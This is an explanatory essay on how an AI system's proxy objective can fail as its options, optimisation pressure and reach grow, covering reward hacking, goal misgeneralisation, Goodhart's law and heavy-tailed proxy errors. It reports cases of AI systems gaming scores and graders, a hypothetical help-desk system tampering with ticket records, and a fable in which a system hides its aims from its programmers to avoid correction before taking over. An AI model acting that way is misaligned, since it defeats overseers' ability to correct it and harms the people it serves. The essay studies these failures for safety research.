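# How an AI system's proxy target generalises as its domain widens from local to global to superintelligent scale

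## What changes when a proxy target is carried from a small task to the whole world?

Designers of AI systems can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they build a system to pursue something close to it that they can measure, such as a test score, a count of clicks or the ratings of human judges. AI safety researchers call this stand-in a proxy. A proxy often works well on the task its designers chose it for. Researchers disagree about what happens when the system meets unfamiliar situations, acts on a whole society or becomes more capable than its supervisors. Some expect a small gap between the proxy and the real aim to end in catastrophe. Others expect the gap to stay small, or expect people to notice it and close it in time.

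### The vocabulary, with a cleaning robot

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a household robot whose designers want a clean house with everything where it belongs. The robot's reward rises as visible clutter falls, so it can earn reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

The clean house is the true objective, which is what the designers, or humanity, want, whether or not anyone can write it down. Low visible clutter is the proxy, the measurable or learned target that the system pursues instead. The specified objective is the reward or loss function that the designers wrote or trained (a loss is a score that training pushes down). For the robot, it might be a formula that subtracts a point for every loose object a camera detects.

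The learned objective is the goal that best describes what the trained system pursues, and it may differ from the specified one. Suppose the designers reward the robot for putting clothes in the laundry basket, and the basket is in the bedroom in every training house. The robot may have learned to carry clothes to the bedroom, but nobody will be able to tell until the basket is moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case in a computer game, where an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as one of two sources of misalignment. The other is a flaw in the specification itself,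 which can lead to reward hacking, where the system scores highly on the specified objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A system can have both problems at once.

Four more terms describe the conditions under which a system works. The training distribution is the range of situations the system trained on and how often each occurred. The robot trained mostly in small flats, a few of them with children and none with a dog. Distribution shift is a change between the situations met in training and those met in use, such as the robot's first house with a dog. The option space is the set of actions or plans that the system can find and carry out. A robot that cannot open cabinets cannot hide anything in them. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the system selects for high values of its target. It is low in a robot that accepts the first plan that leaves the floor fairly clear, and high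 in one that compares a million plans and picks the top scorer. The second robot will hide the toys if that scores even one point better than putting them away.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes r\*(x, y) for the true objective and r̃(x, y) for the proxy, where x is a system's input and y its output. The proxy is misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which r\* ranks the outputs. If a system simply picks its top-ranked output, only the order matters, so every value of r̃ could be wrong without doing harm as long as the order is right. The order also only has to be right among outputs the system can produce. If a robot's proxy ranks toys hidden in cabinets above toys put away, the error makes no difference while the robot cannot open the cabinets, but it begins to matter once the robot gets an arm that can.

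### A boat race in 2016

In the best-known small case of a proxy gone wrong, an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

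The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

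Google DeepMind (2020) later explained the episode as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward equals the change in a number assigned to each position, so a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing from the lap (ignoring any discount for delay). The blocks in CoastRunners gave a new reward every time, so circling was the best policy under the game's scoring rule.

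Nobody was harmed, and the problem looked fixable. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the course, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. It also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but Clark and Amodei noted a weakness in this approach. An agent that has played many games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty might treat leaving the road as unimportant even where the stakes are higher.

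Reward hacking persisted as the systems improved. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers, and argue from their case studies that foundation models, large models trained on internet-scale data, have the same problems and can make them worse. The accounts are a selection of striking stories, so they are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often they happen or how bad they can get. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), who think catastrophe is a serious prospect, grant in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

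### Three scales and five changes

The boat agent worked at local scale, on a bounded task with overseers who could watch and correct it. Global scale means effects on society at large. A system can reach it through wide use, without being especially clever. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. Superintelligent scale here means capability beyond that of the overseers. Marklund and colleagues reserve the word for systems more capable than humans across virtually all domains, but supervision becomes a problem earlier, once the overseers can no longer judge what the system is doing.

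Between a small task and the whole world, five things change:

- The situations met. A racing game has a fixed course. A society keeps producing cases that nobody thought of testing.
- The options available. A more intelligent system finds more plans, and a system with money, robots or access to other computers can carry out more of the plans it finds.
- The optimisation pressure. More computing power and better search let a system press further toward the top of its target.
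- The system's effect on its own surroundings. The boat could not alter the game. A system that much of a population uses can alter people's habits, and with them the data on which its successors train.
- The chance to correct mistakes. OpenAI could stop the game and start another. Some failures at larger scales would leave nobody in a position to start again.

These changes often happen together, but they can also happen separately. The first happens alone in an old story about the US Army, which Eliezer Yudkowsky retells in *Magical Categories* (2008), warning that it may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on photographs of woods with and without camouflaged tanks, and it then classified 100 held-back photographs without an error. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers' tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days and their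 pictures of empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Only the photographs had changed between the two tests, since the network had the same two possible answers and was no more powerful.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows what happens when capability increases and almost nothing else changes. One of its moves broke so many conventions that Go players thought the operator had made an error, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, but the move helped win the game. The program surpassed its human observers at its one task, yet this endangered nobody, because it could only make legal moves on a board and winning was exactly what its designers wanted.

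The opposite combination is wide reach with little capability. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acts at random, it may cause minor problems but probably no disaster, because even getting a change accepted into the codebase takes competence. They attribute the danger to skilled pursuit of the wrong objective. The grid's wide reach still adds some risk, though, because even a modest mistake there affects many people before anyone can undo it.

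Distinguishing the five changes matters most for testing. The philosopher John Danaher gave the name "safety test objection" to the idea that engineers can test a system rigorously in a confined environment and release it only if it behaves well. Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page on a website that explains AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), replies that a weak system in a laboratory and a strong one in the wider world are like two different barrels of balls. Random draws from barrel A give statistical guarantees about the next draws from barrel A. They give none about barrel B, although they may be informative if the two barrels are alike.

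The reply is sound, but it proves less than it may seem, because past observations almost never strictly guarantee anything about new conditions, and people still rely on them sensibly. Arbital accepts this and says that the case for worry needs specific reasons to expect that good behaviour won't carry over. It estimates that people who think alignment is difficult would rate their surprise at such a failure at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

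### The system that makes people smile

Much of this literature uses a thought experiment in which programmers want an AI that makes people happy and train it to produce smiles. Arbital calls its own version an extremely oversimplified fable. Early on, the system has few options and can produce smiles only by doing its assigned tasks well. This pleases people, so smiles and happiness rise together.

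Then the AI gains control of some simple robots and discovers that it can make people smile by tickling them. The programmers reprogram it so that it no longer aims for smiles produced this way. The scale is still local, so the failure is visible, slightly comic and repairable.

The fable goes straight from the laboratory to the cosmos, leaving out the scale of a society. Suppose the smile-counting system runs on the phones of a hundred million people and is no more intelligent than before. Flattery and funny videos might well produce smiles more easily than helping someone through a bad month. Users' habits would adjust, and after a year the system would be serving people unlike those its designers tested it on. Any user could switch it off, but correcting its effect on all of them would take much longer.

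In the last part of the fable, the system becomes able to model people in detail. It works out that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness than good service does. It also remembers the tickling episode and predicts that its programmers would edit its target if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves reassuringly and waits. Eventually it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular computers that meet its definition of happiness as efficiently as possible. In a shorter version on the same page, it makes molecular smiley faces instead.

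Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a similar example, in which a system's goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first the system can do this only by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. Its performance becomes more satisfying as it grows more capable, until it can put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Bostrom concludes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". If so, steady improvement before the turning point is poor evidence of how the system will behave after it.

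Nothing inside the system breaks in either story, and Arbital states this semi-formally. Write V for the true objective and U for the system's target, and set V at zero for the outcome in which nobody runs the system at all. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of plans available early on and Π₂ the wide set available later. The context has changed for the worse when

V(the plan in Π₁ with the highest U) > 0, but V(the plan in Π₂ with the highest U) < 0,

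where U and V stand for expected values. The same U appears on both sides. Doing well at the tasks was the top plan among the few in Π₁. It may still be available in Π₂, with its value intact, but it is no longer at the top.

If designers forbid one bad plan, the system may find another. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, summarises an example from Bostrom. If the goal is to make people smile, paralysing their faces is efficient. If the designers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, the system can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

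Another response is that a machine this intelligent would know what its makers meant. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* accept this, but point out that the machine's goal would still be the smile, because knowing its makers' intention does not replace its goal with theirs. This is correct for a system whose target is already fixed, but it leaves largely open whether designers could make "what we meant" the target from the start.

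The example goes back to 2001, when Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that builders should then hard-wire the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that this could fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would never confuse them with tiny pictures. Yudkowsky replied that many different rules fit the same labelled photographs, and since none of the photographs shows a molecular face, they don't determine whether such a face counts. He added that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not help, because a powerful enough system could wire human faces into a permanent smile. This second reply is stronger because it holds even if Hibbard is right about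 recognition. But it is a little unfair to the original proposal, which also relied on voices and body language, since a forced smile would not satisfy all three. The objection would have to be that some combination of face, voice and posture is also easier to fake than to produce by making people happy.

The story also assumes a mind with a single target that it pursues as far as it can. One reader of the *Superintelligence 12* notes objected that people have many goals and move on once an answer is good enough, and saw no reason for a sensibly designed machine to combine everything into one function. Rewarding a system for smiles also does not guarantee that it will learn to pursue smiles. Its learned objective might be kinder or stranger, and the programmers' only early evidence would be its behaviour on the few options it had at the time.

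## Why can a proxy that works on a small task fail when there are more options?

The smile-counting system became harmful without any change in its goal, because it had more plans to choose from. The same thing can happen to an ordinary office system.

### A help desk with six plans

Suppose 100 customers a day write to a company's help desk. The company wants their problems solved, and it gives an AI system the number of tickets it closes by evening as a proxy. A ticket is the record of one customer's request. At first the system can only write replies. Later the company lets it change the settings of the ticket database, which makes two more plans possible. The scores in the table are invented. The true value of a plan is the number of customers it helps minus the number it harms, compared with not running the system.

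| Plan | Available | Proxy score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every ticket to the human staff | From the start | 0 | 0 |
| Answer in order of arrival | From the start | 55 | +40 |
| Answer the easy questions first | From the start | 70 | +50 |
| Answer the easy questions first and ask the other customers for missing details | From the start | 80 | +65 |
| Close any ticket after an hour without a message from the customer | With database access | 92 | −10 |
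| Close every ticket on arrival | With database access | 100 | −70 |

The proxy and the true objective rank the first four plans in the same order, so an engineer who tested all four would find nothing wrong, and the system would pick the plan worth +65. With database access, it picks the plan worth −70. The plan worth +65 is still available but now ranks third.

Meanwhile, the proxy score of the chosen plan rises from 80 to 100. Adding plans to a list can never lower the highest score on it, so a manager who watches only the proxy will see an improvement or no change, whether the true value of the chosen plan rises or falls.

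The help desk therefore meets the wider-menu condition that Arbital gives: the plan with the highest U has a positive V in the narrow set and a negative V in the wide one. The full version of the condition also specifies whose expectations count. Before the menu grows, the programmers and the system both expect a good result. Afterwards the system itself expects a result that people would rate below zero. It has made no mistake about the facts, so more accurate beliefs would not help. (If the system foresees the bad result before the menu grows and the programmers do not, Arbital calls the case a treacherous turn, which involves concealment.)

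The condition covers only a change from good to bad, but a proxy can also make a system miss a better option. Suppose the help-desk system could rewrite a confusing manual page that prompts half the questions. That might do more good than anything in the table, but it would leave only 50 tickets to close, so the system would never choose it.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable on a set of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy score while lowering the true one. On the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true objective does or trivially gives them all the same score. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects one of the original theorems, states that on a finite set of policies an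 imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a degenerate case.

A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, and the proxy's weights point in even a slightly different direction from the true ones, then some small change to a policy raises its proxy score and lowers its true score. A finite list of policies has gaps between them, so the proxy's weights can be somewhat off and still rank every pair correctly.

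*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive. A proxy fails it by misordering any two policies, even two that the system would never choose. The theorem shows that, for any imperfect proxy, a large enough set of policies always includes two where the proxy favours switching from the better one to the worse one, but it doesn't show that the top-scoring policy is bad.

### Four ways for a measure to stop tracking a goal

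Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms differ in how much they depend on new options. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates all four using height as a proxy for basketball ability.

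Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect measure. If the measure equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest measure also selects for noise, so a coach who recruits by height will get players who are less good than their height suggests. A longer list of candidates makes the disappointment larger. Suppose the goal and the noise follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of four candidates then has an average measured score of about 1.5 and a true score of 0.7. For the best-looking of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The overestimate has tripled, but so has the true score. Garrabrant calls this variant by far the most benign and advises choosing the top candidate anyway. (With noise of other shapes, that advice can fail.)

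Extremal Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law that depends most directly on a wider option space. Height would work quite well as a proxy for ability if a basketball coach recruited from one school. The coach would never meet anyone there like Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The model behind the measure may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register and the readings come out too low.

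Garrabrant also gives an abstract case in which drawing more random points is enough to cause the failure. The proxy and the true value are correlated, but only points inside a large circle are possible. Among a few random points, the one with the highest proxy value usually has a high true value too. After enough draws, the point with the highest proxy value lies at the edge of the circle where the proxy is greatest, and the true value there is only average.

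In causal Goodhart, someone acts to raise the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. The kind of option matters more than the number, because the problem disappears if the system can only choose among existing cases and cannot change them. Closing tickets on arrival is a form of causal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which the person in charge sets the measure directly. When Garrabrant first wrote about causal Goodhart, he could not think of a good AI example, since most AI systems then did not act in settings where it would arise. An agent that can edit the records used to judge it is now a clear example.

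Adversarial Goodhart comes from other agents with goals of their own. For example, aspiring players might lie about their height. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a bounty on rat tails in French-colonial Hanoi, where rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The bounty could fail this way without the government gaining any new options, because the options that mattered were the rat catchers'. This category is the least clearly defined of the four. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim says the joint paper had already described it as less clear than the others and in need of more work.

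Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some plans that themselves act as adversaries. They suggest that as optimisation grows stronger, the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in a rough order, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If this order is right, a developer who has dealt with noise (the regressional variant) in a weak system has learned little about the other three.

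### Why designers overlook the winning plan

Designers often fail to list the dangerous plans in advance, even though they could in principle, and Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how this happens. A designer considers a set of plans Π_N, sees that plan π₁ has the highest score on the proxy U and is also good, and concludes that a system pursuing U will carry out π₁. But the system searches a larger set Π_M, which contains a plan π₀ with a higher expected proxy score, E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], and much less true value. This has the same structure as the wider-menu condition, except that the narrow set contains the plans the designer thought of, so the error can occur before anyone has built or tested anything.

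In a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI's goal should be to gain as much compression of its sensory data as possible. A mind that finds patterns can describe what it sees more briefly, so he expected this goal to produce science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and then compress to almost nothing. This would score far above art and science on Schmidhuber's measure but be worth very little. Arbital attributes the oversight to people looking for plans they would like, which leads them to miss plans like this one.

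Designers can also be wrong about which actions their test environment allows, so even a small task may offer more options than they think. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the score itself was flawed from cases where the scoring was reasonable but the agent found a glitch or omission that let it bypass the task.

The overlooked plan also tends to be strange. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Suppose the help-desk system also divides up 480 minutes of staff time and earns a point for each ticket the staff close. At t minutes per ticket, they close 480/t tickets, so the system earns more points by cutting t until the staff can close every waiting ticket. With 100 tickets waiting, it can stop at 4.8 minutes per ticket.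 With 10,000, it cuts t to less than three seconds, unless something outside the formula prevents it.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several duties shift effort towards those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on this proof and concludes that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. The direction of the distortion is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds because reward hacking here includes slight neglect of an unmeasured duty as well as disaster.

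Capping the score doesn't fully remove the incentive for extreme actions. Arbital describes an agent told to fill a cauldron, which floods the workplace because more water earns more points. The designers change the score to 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. If the agent values even tiny increases in its chance of success, it can still raise that chance from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. An agent that accepted any plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance of success wouldn't need helpers, but its goal wouldn't rule them out. Arbital points out that a single maximising step elsewhere in its search could lead it to choose a plan that includes them.

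### Patches and their neighbours

When the company discovers a bad plan, it can forbid it. If it forbids closing tickets on arrival, the help-desk system moves to the plan with the next-highest score, closing tickets after an hour of silence, which is milder but still harmful. If the company forbids that too, the system returns to the plan worth +65 and passes every test on the six plans, but those tests don't show what it will do when it gains another tool.

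Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer example of a system that pursues human happiness. The programmers subtract 100 points for giving people heroin, and the system switches to cocaine. They ban the known drugs, and it plans research into new ones. After several more rounds, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each patch adds a penalty Pᵢ to the current target Uᵢ (Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ) and works until the system has more options. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned plan scored highly for a reason. A similar plan that avoids the wording of the ban will often score highly for the same reason.

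Arbital lists preconditions for this, so the claim is narrower than it is often taken to be. The system must be searching for whatever serves its target. The domain must be too rich for the designers to describe every variant of a plan. In tic-tac-toe they can check every square, so they can ban the centre without missing a near-equivalent move. The designers must also lack an exact test of success. Chess is too rich to check exhaustively, but a program with an exact definition of checkmate doesn't need endless patches to specify which positions count as wins.

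*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) notes that blocking one exploit can leave other routes open. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found a similar problem in a simulation of a society that closes loopholes as systems exploit them. When training was extended from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many patches blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. Patches do sometimes work. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test for AI agents, an agent exploited the automatic grader during training. One additional check stopped it and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, possibly because the check was not specific to any task.

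Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Arbital's page. He agreed that "maximise X, minus a penalty for Y" looks doomed, so he expected reasonable people to build something else. The page's author replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich space whatever their designers intended. Christiano is right that the story counts against only one method of design, but people still use patches. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that the standard response to exploits in agent benchmarks is to fix each one after discovery, and that new ones surface with every model generation.

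### When are the added options dangerous?

Adding options turns a good choice into a bad one only if at least one new plan scores higher on the proxy than the current favourite and is also bad by the true objective. At the help desk, a harmful plan with a proxy score of 75 would not have changed the choice.

The part about the proxy is easy to satisfy. If the proxy scores of old and new plans come from the same distribution, expanding from four tested plans to 1,000 plans in total makes it 99.6 percent likely that the highest-scoring plan is untested. But an untested plan may still be good. For example, if the help desk starts serving customers in a second language, the new plans resemble the old ones, and the proxy will probably rank them about as well. A wider search is also harmless when the target is exact, as it was for AlphaGo.

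A proxy is more likely to fail when it omits something that takes resources to provide, since a plan can then use those resources to raise the score instead. It is also more likely to fail when the new options include changing the measurement, because faking a result is often easier than achieving it. Both conditions become common as a system moves from a closed task to open-ended work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* observes that fixed tests cannot cover the range of possible interactions in such work.

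High-scoring bad options are much more common in some sets of tasks than in others, even when the tasks are similar. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for programming and computer tasks whose automatic tests accept a wrong solution. In single attempts, an attacking model got wrong solutions accepted on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from one benchmark, 9 of 112 from another and 2 of 62 from a third. These are minimum figures, since a more persistent attacker might find more. Still, the spread suggests that careful checking can make such options much rarer.

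A bad option also has no effect until the system finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small language model graded another model's answers during training. The grader failed many prepared probes, but the model in training did not exploit it. A more accurate grader built from the same small model was exploited. In the paper's own experiments, the more accurate grader was exploited in all three training runs and the weaker one in a single run. Counting a grader's flaws is therefore a poor way to predict which ones a system will use. A system that behaves well because it has not found a flaw may find it after an upgrade, even if its tools and surroundings stay the same.

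## When does pursuing a proxy harder make things worse?

A system can also go wrong by searching a fixed set of options more thoroughly. The help-desk system, for instance, might draft ten thousand replies to a customer instead of four and send the one with the best proxy score. This extra optimisation pressure raises the proxy score, but its effect on the true value depends on the proxy's errors, especially the rare, very large ones.

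### Errors that follow a bell curve

An option's proxy score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves). If a system picks an option with a score of m, how much of m is true value?

Take V and subtract some multiple b of U, choosing b so that the remainder, V − bU, is uncorrelated with U. This requires b = cov(V, U) / var(U). Because the error is independent of the true value, cov(V, U) is just var(V), and var(U) is var(V) + var(X). For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore

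E[V | U = m] = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If the true value and the error have equal variance, a proxy score of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5 and a score of 4 predicts 2. The expected true value is lower than the score but still rises with it. This holds even if the error has nine times the variance of the true value, although a score of 4 then predicts only 0.4.

Real errors are seldom independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when the two are jointly normal with covariance c. At high scores, the predicted true value per point of proxy score becomes

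(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c).

The numerator of this fraction is the covariance between the proxy and the true value. If it is positive in an ordinary sample of options, it stays positive however hard the system pursues the proxy. If var(V) = 1, var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. But this proxy was misleading from the start, and a modest test would have shown this. In the favourable case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign", the proxy gradually loses its power to rank the top scorers against one another, yet their average true value keeps rising.

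A proxy that helps at first and does harm later therefore needs something other than bell curves.

### Rare and enormous errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. Human height has a light tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Personal wealth has a heavy tail.

Suppose that the true value still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. True value alone would produce a score of at least 10 about once in 10²³ options, while error alone would do so once in a thousand, so almost every score that high is due to error. The average true value is about 1.3 among options that score at least 3, 0.3 among those that score at least 10, and 0.03 among those that score at least 100. Selecting for higher scores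 therefore helps at first, but eventually picks options that are, on average, barely better than ones chosen at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its average over all options in the limit of high proxy scores. "Catastrophic" overstates this result, because the system does no worse on average than if it had chosen at random.

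El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In their example, the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the proxy's error is exponentially distributed, the true value rises and then levels off as the proxy is optimised harder (the weak form). If the error follows a power law, such as 1/x³, the true value rises and then drops sharply (the strong form). An option with a lower true value needs a larger error to pass a given score threshold. Under a power law, options that need larger errors also tend to pass the threshold by more, so the worst options above it tend to have the highest scores.

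The drop can begin early. As a rule of thumb for this setting, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true value, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the true value has a ceiling. When the true value also follows a power law, the drop can come much later (in one of their plots, at about the top one in four million). If the true value has the heavier tail of the two, the proxy becomes more reliable the harder a system pursues it.

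In the cases so far, the worst outcome was a return to the average, but the loss can be unlimited if the errors are most extreme where the true value is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the problem. But the error has a heavier tail for worse options. As the system selects for higher scores, it increasingly picks the worst options, and the expected true value falls without limit. Tampering with a measurement could have this structure, since the help-desk plan that closes every ticket on arrival does the most harm and has the most inflated score.

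The weight of the tails does not settle everything once error and true value are linked. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors go with low true values, and the true value falls *faster* when the error's tail is lighter. They also suggest that when both tails are light, dependence does not change the result, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. The true value follows a bell curve, and the error is zero except for middling options (those with true values between −1 and 1), where it follows a bell curve twice as wide. Every tail is light and the error averages zero at each true value. At high enough scores, nearly all the winners are nonetheless middling options, so their average true value cannot stay above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1. Either way the gain is limited.)

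### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score highly with the reward model. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

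KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

where P(y) is the new model's probability of giving output y and Q(y) is the starting model's. It is zero if the two models behave identically. Sampling two answers and keeping the better one costs about 0.19 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting model, some new model has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Such a model moves a tiny amount of probability to extremely high scores. Take scores with the 1/x³ tail, and consider a model that behaves as before except that once in 100,000 answers it produces something that scores above a million. Its average score rises by more than 10 points, while its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Its usefulness hardly changes, because the other 99,999 in every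 100,000 answers are as useful as before. This doesn't work if the scores follow a bell curve, because scores that high are so improbable under the starting model that the KL penalty for producing them grows faster than the gain in average score.

The theorem guarantees that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training under a KL penalty would more likely raise the score and the divergence together, which could allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence at a fixed level.

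They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from an ordinary chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Results from random strings of text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found some, but the chat model was so unlikely to write them that using the best one just 1 percent of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and the tail of the score is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Still, a KL penalty does not seem likely to fail in this way with either reward model.

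### Is the bad case the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Avoiding it, they say, requires the proxy's error to have a thinner tail than the true value. They think this condition is unlikely to hold because human preferences are so complicated that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves free. Nobody can measure the tails to find out where the harm begins, because nobody can write down the true objective.

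The condition is stricter than the mathematics requires. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no ceiling, and the error is independent of it and has a tail lighter than exponential, the expected true value rises without limit. Even a bell-curve error with nine times the variance of the true value permits steady gains. If the true value is bounded and the error is exponential, the true value plateaus but does not decline.

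The danger of a heavy-tailed error comes from a single dimension along which the error can grow extremely large, such as a record of results that the system can edit. Whether such a dimension exists depends on the system. Having many free dimensions does not by itself produce a heavy tail, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a bell curve, at least away from the extremes.

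Maier and colleagues concede that their theorems cover only specific families of distributions and that the relevant tails are inaccessible. This uncertainty supports caution, and a serious possibility of harm is enough to justify their main recommendation, that developers limit how far they optimise such systems. But the uncertainty does not show that the harmful case is more likely than the others. Calling the harmful case the "default" also assumes that optimisation pressure keeps rising. In Marklund and colleagues' model, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed proxy for outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, but the same system produces valuable results if its capability is held to the right level.

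The better argument for Maier and colleagues' view concerns systems that alter their own surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that feedback loops often generate power laws. They simulated a recommender system choosing content for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure used to select an algorithm had one number wrong, so it underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal. The highest score any candidate got on the true goal was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that an example this simple is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that the top scorer on a measure can do badly on the true goal even when the two have a correlation of 0.8.

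### Walking into a fence

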